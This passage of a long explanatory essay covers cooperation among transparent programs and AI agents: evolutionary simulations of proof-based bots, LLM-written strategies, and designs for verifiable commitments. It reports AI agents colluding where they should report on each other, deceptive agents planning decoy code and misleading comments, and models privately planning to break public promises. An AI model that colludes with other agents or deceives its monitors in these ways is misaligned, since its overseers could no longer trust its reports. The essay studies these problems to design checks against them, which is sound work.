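| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot | 3 | −1 |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 0 |
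| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its move | 3 | −1 |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection | 2 | −1 |

The payoffs of DBot and EBot against DupocBot depend on the open question about proving that a search fails. The table assumes that DupocBot can't find the proof it needs. If it can, both get 2.

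The researchers let 1,000 random starting populations evolve by replicator dynamics. All ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. DupocBot survived every time and made up at least 15% of the final population. In 955 runs it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and in eight it was the only survivor. These three programs cooperate with one another, so once the others are gone, each earns 2 and selection no longer favours any of them.

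DupocBot keeps the exploiters out. DefectBot, DBot and EBot could invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot could invade a population of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight programs can earn more than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with a probability of at least one ninth. There is also an equilibrium without DupocBot, in which both players mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot and cooperate with each other 61% of the time, but no population settled there.

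The result was fairly robust. One check added CupodTrollBot and a similar program, DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so it gives 3 points to DefectBot and none to DupocBot. Even so, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and most of the rest were still near full defection when the simulation ended. When the researchers added two more proof-based programs, all populations again reached full cooperation. One of the two acts exactly like DupocBot towards the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. Several conditional cooperators with different code may therefore protect a population against rivals that single out one of them.

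In another check, DupocBot could find the disputed proofs about DBot and EBot. Cooperation fell slightly, to 95.9% of populations, because DBot and EBot then got 2 from DupocBot instead of −1.

### Seeing only part of the opponent

In a second set of simulations, each program receives only a clue about its opponent, which gives the probability that the opponent is each of the eight programs. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with reaches a minimum, which Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution. A program with a caution of 0.8, for example, cooperates only if the clue gives at least an 80% probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

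They measure transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the clue removes:

t = 1 − H(B|S)/H(B),

where H(B) is the uncertainty before the clue and H(B|S) is the average uncertainty after it. With eight equally likely programs, H(B) is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. A transparency of 0 means that the clue reveals nothing, and 1 means that it always identifies the opponent.

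With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. If transparency rises to 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. These figures are for clues based on behaviour, which assign more probability to programs that act like the real opponent. The researchers also tried clues based on how similar the programs' code is. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation appeared, in steps of 0.01.

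| Caution | Clues from behaviour | Clues from code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is so abrupt partly because all the programs in a simulation are equally cautious, so each switches its move when a probability crosses the same threshold. Averaged over the six caution levels, cooperation rises with transparency in six steps.

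Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, they instead kept cycling among four programs, and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time. The single threshold also depends on the assumption about DBot and EBot. If DupocBot can find the proofs, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it can also appear at low transparency and disappear at levels in between.

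Duclaux and colleagues consider this cooperation unwelcome because it represents collusion between AI agents that ought to report on each other. For someone relying on these reports, the thresholds show how much the agents can learn about each other before collusion becomes possible.

In these simulations, whoever sets up the encounter decides how much the programs can see of each other. All programs are equally transparent, and neither reading nor being read lowers their payoffs. No program can gain by hiding, so the results show which decision rules succeed when every program is transparent, but not whether transparent agents would beat opaque ones.

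### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the competing programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave agents built on Kimi K2 one of three goals. Payoff maximisers had to score as highly as possible. Cooperative agents had to score highly without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever this helped them.

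Two agents met for ten stages. At each stage, both wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other. Before writing, each agent saw the history and its opponent's previous program. The new program could also read the opponent's current code while it played.

The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by each collecting only their own colour.

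Every type of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against what their opponent had done before, and deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while making its program look as if it simply headed for the nearest coin. The plan included a decoy function and a misleading comment, but the finished program contained neither, so anyone reading it could see what it did.

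Programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler from stage to stage as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, while programs for the Coin Game generally became more complex. In both games, programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, and from the second stage on, 90.1% of programs showed a clear reaction to the opponent's previous program. But the agents increasingly relied on the record of past play, so a good record may partly replace reading code when rivals meet often.

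Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs between types to simulate selection. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which type won. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. If they are right, conditional cooperation may be harder to sustain in complicated work, where it is harder to express in readable code.

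These results come from one model, and its successors may write much better programs for the Coin Game. The three types differ only in their instructions. Every agent had to reveal its code, so this experiment has no opaque competitor either.

### Learners that stop looking

Agents may also change by learning during play instead of being replaced by more successful types. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied pairs of learners that can predict each other's moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner adjusts four probabilities: that it predicts its opponent's move before acting, that it cooperates without predicting, that it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and that it cooperates after predicting defection. It must act without predicting with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Some combinations of these probabilities reproduce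 Oesterheld's simulating program, so the learners could in principle discover it.

Simple learners, which improve their own payoff as though the opponent were not learning, ended up always defecting. More sophisticated learners, which account for how changes in their own behaviour affect what the opponent learns, averaged about 29 points with suitable settings. Full cooperation scores 30 and mutual defection 10. Only the simple learners failed to reach cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this work as showing that transparent learners do not reach it.

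Hutter also started simple learners close to Oesterheld's program, with each copying its opponent's predicted move about 95% of the time. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that reciprocates but sometimes defects by accident, always cooperating scores slightly better than copying, because copying a defection can set off a chain of retaliation. The learners therefore predicted each other less and less, even though making predictions didn't reduce their payoffs. A learner has little reason to cooperate with an opponent that no longer predicts its move, and the learners gradually stopped rewarding cooperation.

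The sophisticated learners did worse in the game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players and each wants the other to give way. One learner could force its opponent to yield by moving towards unconditional defection. With some versions that looked far ahead, each learner expected the other to yield, and both got the worst payoff.

### When an opaque rival can join

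Critch and colleagues argue that DupocBots could strongly affect any population they are part of, because they reward cooperation only when they can verify it. In each encounter with a DupocBot, a cooperator gains 3 points by being legible (2 instead of −1), and an opaque defector would gain 2 points by becoming a legible cooperator. DupocBots also cooperate with other agents that reward legible cooperation. Critch and colleagues pose the open problem of finding the conditions under which a population containing DupocBots will evolve until every agent rewards legible cooperation.

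None of these studies includes an agent that gains by being opaque, but a simple calculation shows what such an agent could change. Suppose a population contains only DupocBots, whose share is x, and opaque defectors. Each opaque defector earns a bonus of b points per encounter because its design doesn't have to be legible. The bonus can stand for greater accuracy, faster work or any other advantage an agent loses by being legible.

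Two DupocBots get 2 each, while a DupocBot and an opaque defector get 0 from each other, apart from the defector's bonus. DupocBots therefore average 2x and defectors average b. Under replicator dynamics, x changes at the rate

x(1 − x)(2x − b),

so DupocBots spread only if x is greater than b/2. If the bonus is 0.5, they need to start with more than a quarter of the population. If it is 2 or more, they can never spread.

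When the bonus b is zero, any share of DupocBots grows, however small, which helps explain why cooperation won every time in the main simulations. Even a tiny bonus stops a single DupocBot from spreading through a large population of defectors. With a bonus of 0.5 and starting shares drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, DupocBots would win only 75% of the time.

Rare DupocBots also spread slowly when there is no bonus, because they gain only when they meet one another. If they start at 0.1% of the population instead of 1%, they take about ten times as long to reach 50%.

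### Choosing partners

DupocBots do better if they can find one another. Suppose a DupocBot manages to pair with another DupocBot in a fraction a of its encounters and meets a random agent in the rest. It then averages 2[a + (1 − a)x], while the opaque defectors still get b. DupocBots spread when

x > (b − 2a)/(2 − 2a).

With b = 0.5, the threshold falls from 25% to about 17% if programs can choose a partner in one encounter out of ten. If they can choose in more than a quarter of encounters, the threshold disappears and even a very small group can grow.

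Looking for partners takes effort, though. Suppose a DupocBot searches until it finds another one, and examining each candidate reduces its payoff by s. It examines 1/x candidates on average, so its average payoff is 2 − s/x, which is more than b when x is above s/(2 − b). For b = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the threshold is about 3%. A public list of agents with verified code would lower s, and so might help legible agents spread while they are rare, even if it didn't reduce the bonus for being opaque.

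### Cooperators that save the cost of reading

Once most agents can be trusted, an agent can save effort by cooperating with everyone without reading them. The next table adds CooperateBots to the population and assumes that reading each opponent lowers a DupocBot's payoff by 0.1. The defector's bonus is again 0.5, and each row gives the payoffs of the agent named at the left.

| | Meets DupocBot | Meets CooperateBot | Meets opaque defector |
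|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 1.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Opaque defector | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

CooperateBots do better than DupocBots whenever defectors make up less than 10% of the population. So if DupocBots drive the defectors out, CooperateBots begin to replace the DupocBots. When CooperateBots reach about half of the population, defectors earn more than anyone else and return.

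All three types earn 1.7 when the population is 50% DupocBots, 40% CooperateBots and 10% defectors, but this balance is unstable. After a small disturbance, the shares begin to swing, and each swing is nearly four times as large as the last. The swings grow until the defectors take over, whereas in Rtischev's model such cycles stay the same size. The defectors take over from almost any starting mixture. The DupocBots are then too rare to recover, because with reading costs they need more than 30% of the population to beat the defectors.

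If neither reading nor being legible lowers an agent's payoff, CooperateBots and DupocBots earn the same once the defectors have gone, and the defectors can't return as long as CooperateBots make up less than two thirds of the population. That is why the two could coexist in the simulations of Duclaux and colleagues. If reading lowered payoffs by a smaller amount, the population would drift towards CooperateBots more slowly, but in this calculation any reduction eventually leads to the same collapse.

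In practice, mistakes or new entrants might prevent this drift by keeping the share of defectors above 10%, which would keep reading worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that a DupocBot reads every opponent afresh. If it could recognise programs it had already checked, reading might require so little extra effort that the drift would take a very long time.

Another solution is to stop rewarding agents that cooperate with everyone. The philosopher Peter Danielson explored this idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992), using simple programs that could inspect one another. He compared conditional cooperators, which cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them, to reciprocal cooperators, which also require that the other's cooperation depend on their own. Reciprocal cooperators exploit agents that would cooperate regardless. This stops those agents from spreading, which would allow defectors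 to spread too.

With the payoffs above, reciprocal cooperators get 1.9 from each other, while a CooperateBot in their population gets −1 and an opaque defector gets 0.5. Neither can invade, so reading survives even though it lowers the reader's payoff. But reciprocal cooperators must first exceed 30% of the population to displace opaque defectors, unless they can choose their partners.

PrudentBot is a proof-based reciprocal cooperator, though it is still an open question whether two PrudentBots cooperate. A reciprocal cooperator has to establish more about its rivals than DupocBot does, so it needs them to be more legible.

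## Designs that show the decision rule and little else

An agent deciding whether to cooperate with a rival needs to know how the rival will choose its move, but not how it writes software or the highest price it would pay. Many of the disadvantages of legibility come from exposing or retraining these other parts of an agent, so a designer may be able to avoid them by making only the decision rule legible.

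Designs that attempt this can be compared by whether they reveal what the rival's decision depends on, whether they stop the agent from changing what it does while looking the same, and whether they keep the agent's values (such as its bargaining limit) and methods private.

### A small program that controls the promise

An agent can leave skilled work to an opaque model and give a short, readable program sole control over the actions it has promised to take. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes current agents as working in two steps. The language model proposes an action, such as sending an email or transferring money, by naming a tool and its settings, and separate software called the execution layer carries it out. The readable program belongs in the execution layer because that is where the agent keeps or breaks its promise.

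For the two programmers deciding whether to share disk space, the program might look like this:

```
at the deadline:
    report = get_attestation(rival)
    if report.valid and report.program == my_program:
        open_disk()
    else:
        close_disk()

whenever the model requests a tool:
    if tool in SAFE_TOOLS:      # none of these can affect the disk
        run(tool)
    else:
        refuse()
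```

This design adds a model to Tennenholtz's copy-matching program. Exact matching easily fails when each side writes its own code, but here only the short program has to match. Two owners could therefore use a published standard for that program and still run different models.

The promise binds only if the program controls four things:

- **Every route to the disk.** The model must not hold the disk's password or have any tool that could close the disk or fill it up. Agents often delegate tasks to other agents, which may delegate further, so the same limits must apply to all of them.
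- **The evidence.** The program obtains the attestation itself. If it asked the model whether the rival was trustworthy, the model would in effect make the decision.
- **The timing.** The program acts at the deadline without waiting for the model. If it only filtered the model's requests, it could block a forbidden action but couldn't make the agent keep a promise to act.
- **Its own replacement.** Neither the model nor the owner can edit the program or switch it off until the deal is over.

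A rival reads roughly one page of code and never sees the model's weights. The owner doesn't have to retrain the model, so its capability stays the same, and the rival learns nothing worth copying. Code this short is also fairly easy to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested language models as readers on strategies that averaged 76 lines, and the best model judged up to 88% of them correctly. Formal verification could remove most of the remaining doubt about a program this short.

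A model's public promise is a poor substitute for showing its decision rule. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, a model planned privately, announced an action and then acted. Where deception was most common, the model had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements it broke. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

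Language models cooperate when they can hand the decision to a public rule. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without help, the models defected throughout. In one version, each model could delegate its move to a mediator whose full plan was public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the study's payoffs, an agent facing a delegator gets 2 by delegating and 0 by defecting. Against anyone else, delegating and defecting give the same payoff. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and it doesn't have to inspect the other model.

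Of the four mechanisms in *CoopEval*, mediation and contracts with side payments produced the most cooperation. Selection by replicator dynamics increased cooperation further. A commitment program can replace the mediator without involving another third party, as long as each side can attest to its own copy of the program.

A designer could go further and write the agent's whole strategy as code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that agents can't usefully take each other's weights as input, because there are too many weights and many different sets of them produce the same behaviour. In their system, a language model writes a strategy as source code and revises it after reading the opponent's code. The method worked in simple coordination games and a foraging game on a grid. But it exposes everything the agent knows about playing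 the game, and it suits only tasks that a program can do well.

The main weakness of a commitment program is that it governs only actions that code can recognise. It can guarantee that a disk opens or a payment goes through, but if the deal is for a market report, the opaque model can still deliver a bad one without changing the program. A rule such as "pay if the work is good" doesn't help if the payer's own model judges the work, because its owner could change that model without changing the rule.

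### A translator for the work

A separate translator can make some of this work checkable. Kim and Lee left a trained solver unchanged and had a second model restate its solutions for a weaker verifier. This removed nearly all of the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when one model is trained to be both correct and easy to check. The translated solutions were right on 56.9% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for a single model trained for both goals.

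The training resembles the earlier contest between provers and verifiers. The main difference is that the translator, in its helpful role, must keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong, instead of finding the correct one itself. Kim and Lee proved that the translator always keeps the answer at the contest's ideal end point, and in tests it did so on 99.8% of 1,024 problems.

The rival sees a finished solution, while the solver's weights and original reasoning stay hidden. The agent uses extra computing time to run a second model, the translator, but loses almost no accuracy. The rival doesn't have to trust the translator, because it can run its own verifier.

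How much the reader gains is less certain. The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and the verifier had only 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody tested whether people could check the translated solutions more easily, though Kim and Lee noticed that the solutions became shorter and better organised. With a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters, they saw little improvement in legibility, so the method may not help readers that are much weaker than the agent.

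The translation also only has to match the solver's answer, so it may give reasons the solver never used. This is harmless in mathematics, where a reader can check the argument itself. But "this agent will cooperate" is a claim about the agent, and even an excellent argument for it is worthless if the agent remains free to defect. So a translator is more useful for work an agent delivers than for promises it makes. Its translations also give copiers clean worked examples to train on.

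### A similarity score in place of code

An agent can reveal even less by letting its rival see only a single number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study games in which each player submits a policy. Before choosing a move, each policy receives only a number that measures how different the two policies are.

The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, with one point added to every payoff. Each player chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

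If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and get 2. Suppose the first player lowers their threshold to 1 − δ, where δ is at most one half. The gap is now δ, so the first player cooperates with probability 1 − 2δ and the second with probability 1 − δ. The first player's average payoff is

3(1 − δ) − (1 − 2δ) = 2 − δ.

The first player saves a little by defecting more often, but loses more because the second player then defects more often too. Raising the threshold doesn't help, since it only makes the second player defect more. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although mutual defection is also one.

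Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single score, if it measures difference suitably, can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least their floor, which is as much as full access to code achieves. They also proved that the best equilibrium in a symmetric game like this one gives both players the same payoff under certain conditions, including that nothing looks more similar to a policy than its exact copy. A score can therefore rule out unequal deals that readable code would allow, which leaves the players less to disagree about.

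Agents have trouble learning this kind of cooperation by themselves. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns improving their responses to each other. All 26 pairs that started from random weights ended at or near mutual defection.

The researchers then prepared other networks by training each to do well against exact copies of itself and against random opponents, which in this game means cooperating with copies and defecting against the rest. Just after this preparation, the pairs cooperated almost fully. They later unlearned some of this cooperation, but 26 of 28 pairs still ended up cooperating partially. The average payoff across all 28 was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from defection to cooperation. Real rivals differ from random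 networks, and an agent prepared this way might cooperate with a skilled defector that looks similar enough to it.

In the threshold example, a player can't defect more often without changing the score, but it could if the score were based on separate tests. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told each of nine language models how similar it was to its opponent in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

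Many of the models reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice. Suppose that if one player switches to defecting, the opponent also switches with probability b. Defecting then gains 1 point and loses 3b on average, so cooperating is better when b is above one third. Philosophers disagree about this argument, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by looking at the people who submit the policies, since changing a policy does change the score its opponent sees.

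The stated source of the score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score supposedly came from coin tosses or dice rolls. Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. With scores from questions about morality or personality, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved almost none with scores from a very hard exam, on which their answers often differed. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and achieved 62% of the gain.

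A rival could answer the test questions as expected and then defect, while an honest agent with an unusual design may score too low to be trusted. Comparing code more loosely may help with small differences. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had DeepSeek-V3 write pairs of programs that looked for similarities in each other's code without agreeing on a text beforehand. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. But the game lasted 20 rounds and the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the programs may have relied partly on past moves.

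A score reveals very little to the rival and takes almost no effort to read. But someone has to compare the two policies to produce the score, and that party sees both unless the comparison takes place in an enclave.

### Negotiation that leaves no memory

Some secrets are hard to sell because a buyer has to see them first. An investor won't pay for an invention without knowing what it is, but once the inventor has explained it, the investor no longer needs to pay. Non-disclosure agreements help only if the inventor can detect a breach and prove it in court.

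Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that AI agents negotiate inside a secure enclave:

1. The inventor gives the invention to one agent, and the investor gives another agent a maximum budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, which makes an offer or leaves.
3. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
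4. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the invention and the whole conversation.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 to the inventor alone. Without the enclave, the inventor keeps it secret and gets 40, and the investor gets nothing. With the enclave, the agents in Stephenson and colleagues' model split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

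Stephenson and colleagues found that both sides still gain on average if their agents' errors are not too large. The budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can refuse an offer that is too low.

The enclave has to resist theft, and a more valuable secret is more tempting to steal. The proposed remedy is to split the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. If each provider's breach has a probability p of coming to light, and discovery costs each colluder C, stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

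kC[1 − (1 − p)^k]/(1 − p)^k.

If p is one half and C is $1 million, the limit is $1 million for a single provider and $21 million when three have to collude. An inventor with a secret worth more than the limit can show only part of it.

Proving single facts about the invention would reveal less, but it might mislead the buyer. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, when the product is actually an elephant. A single fact can also help a competitor, who may save years of work by learning that something is possible.

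Rival agents could use the same kind of enclave to inspect each other's decision rules, which would suit the conditional disclosure described earlier. But deletion protects a secret only after the talks, because during them the rival's agent can still use a bargaining limit it has read, unless it has already committed to a way of dividing the gains. Access through an enclave also doesn't make an opaque network any easier to understand.

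*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats forgetting as a form of commitment that people can't make, because they can't choose what to forget. Forgetting has uses beyond selling secrets. For example, a bargainer that forgets earlier offers can't delay a deal to build a reputation for stubbornness. But attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. The result of a negotiation can also leak information. If a rival sets its agent to walk away only when the secret has a certain property, the rival learns something about the secret from whether a deal follows, and could learn much more from repeated negotiations.

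Current language models may also fail to use the protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models answer a buyer's questions about an invention. Another model scored how much each one revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the seller's model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave | 0.445 |
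| It was in an enclave, and attestation succeeded | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but attestation failed | 0.091 |

On average, an unsupported claim of security increased disclosure far more than adding successful attestation did, but the effect of attestation varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much with successful attestation as with the claim alone, while GPT-4o revealed about 71% less. All ten models revealed less when attestation failed. The models were not really in an enclave, but this probably mattered little because they could judge their surroundings only from the text they received.

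In an earlier trial with the strategy game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in this way formed fewer and weaker alliances than models negotiating normally. An owner could avoid this by having a commitment program check the attestation and decide what to disclose.

### Explanations with spot checks

An agent can make specific claims about a proposal and let a rival check some of them, instead of letting the rival read its rule. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed financial positions and a risk manager that approved or rejected them.

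With each proposal, the trader submitted a short text and four claims in a fixed format. The claims stated whether the position was a hedge or a speculation, whether its risk and its exposure to price changes were each within limits, and how confident the trader was. Each proposal had a set probability of being audited by the risk manager, who then compared some or all of the claims with the true figures.

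The claims made the most difference for proposals that followed the rules but came close to the limits. The risk manager approved at least about 96% of these with claims and at most about 9% without them. When 30% of proposals were audited, the two agents' combined payoff averaged 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. At most about 1% of the approved proposals broke the rules.

The audits themselves probably contributed little to this result. Approval was just as high when the risk manager never audited anything, and proposals without claims failed mainly because the risk manager had a rule to reject unclear cases. The payoffs also gave the trader a reason to lie. Let V be the gain from getting a bad proposal approved, L the penalty for a detected lie and p the chance of detection. Ignoring the small cost of writing the claims, lying pays on average unless

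p ≥ V/(V + L).

In the standard setting, the gain from an undetected lie (V) was 1 and the penalty for a detected one (L) was 2, so the chance of detection (p) had to be at least one third to deter lying. In a setting designed to tempt the trader, V was 2 and L was 1, which raised the minimum to two thirds. Audits of 30% of proposals can't detect more than 30% of lies, so a trader that cared only about its payoff would have lied in both settings. But only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved proposals, respectively, broke the rules. GPT-4.1 was probably reporting honestly for other reasons, and a hostile rival might lie. At this audit rate, the penalty would have to be at least 2.3 times the gain to deter a rival that cared only about its payoff.

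Checking one claim instead of four hardly affected the share of bad approvals. Audits would then take very little work, but the one-claim audits never found a problem, so the result is weak evidence that they deter lying. Bańka and Chudziak also didn't test ordinary prose explanations alone, so the benefit may come partly from the extra information rather than the checkable format.

The design reveals only the claims and needs no retraining, and the explanations averaged 17 or 18 words. The main difficulty in using it between rivals is that the auditor needs a way to verify the claims. An attested record could confirm an account balance or the size of a position, but the auditor has no record against which to check an opaque model's claim that it intends to hedge.

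### The three tests together

The table applies the three tests to each design.

| Design | Reveals what the rival's decision depends on | Rules out undetectable deviations | Keeps values and methods private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment program | Yes, for actions that code can control | Yes, with attestation and no other route to those actions | Yes, apart from any limits written into the rule |
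| Translator | For work that a reader can check, but not for future conduct | Only as far as the verifier catches wrong answers | Hides the solver's reasoning but shows a worked solution |
| Similarity score | Only if it measures how the agents make this decision | Only if every relevant change alters the score | Yes, except from whoever calculates it |
| Enclave negotiation | Yes, if the agents disclose it and can understand it | For the attested program, but not for what happens outside | After failed talks, but not during them |
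| Spot-checked claims | Only what the claims cover | Only if audits find the truth and penalties are high enough | Yes, apart from the claims and the records behind them |

The commitment program works best for promises that code can carry out, and the other designs can handle some of the others. For example, an agent could use a commitment program to make payments, a translator to show that its calculations are right, and an enclave to discuss an invention. The three designs don't interfere with one another, and none requires changes to the model that does the skilled work. But these studies tested the designs separately, and a combination would have more connections for an attacker to exploit.

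Promises that depend on judgement are the hardest for a rival to inspect. If an agent promises to negotiate in good faith or to work carefully on a piece of software, no short program can enforce the promise, and a score may not reveal a change of mind. A rival can make such a deal safer by breaking it into small stages and having a commitment program release each payment only after the work passes an agreed test. The rival still bears the risk of any fault the test misses.
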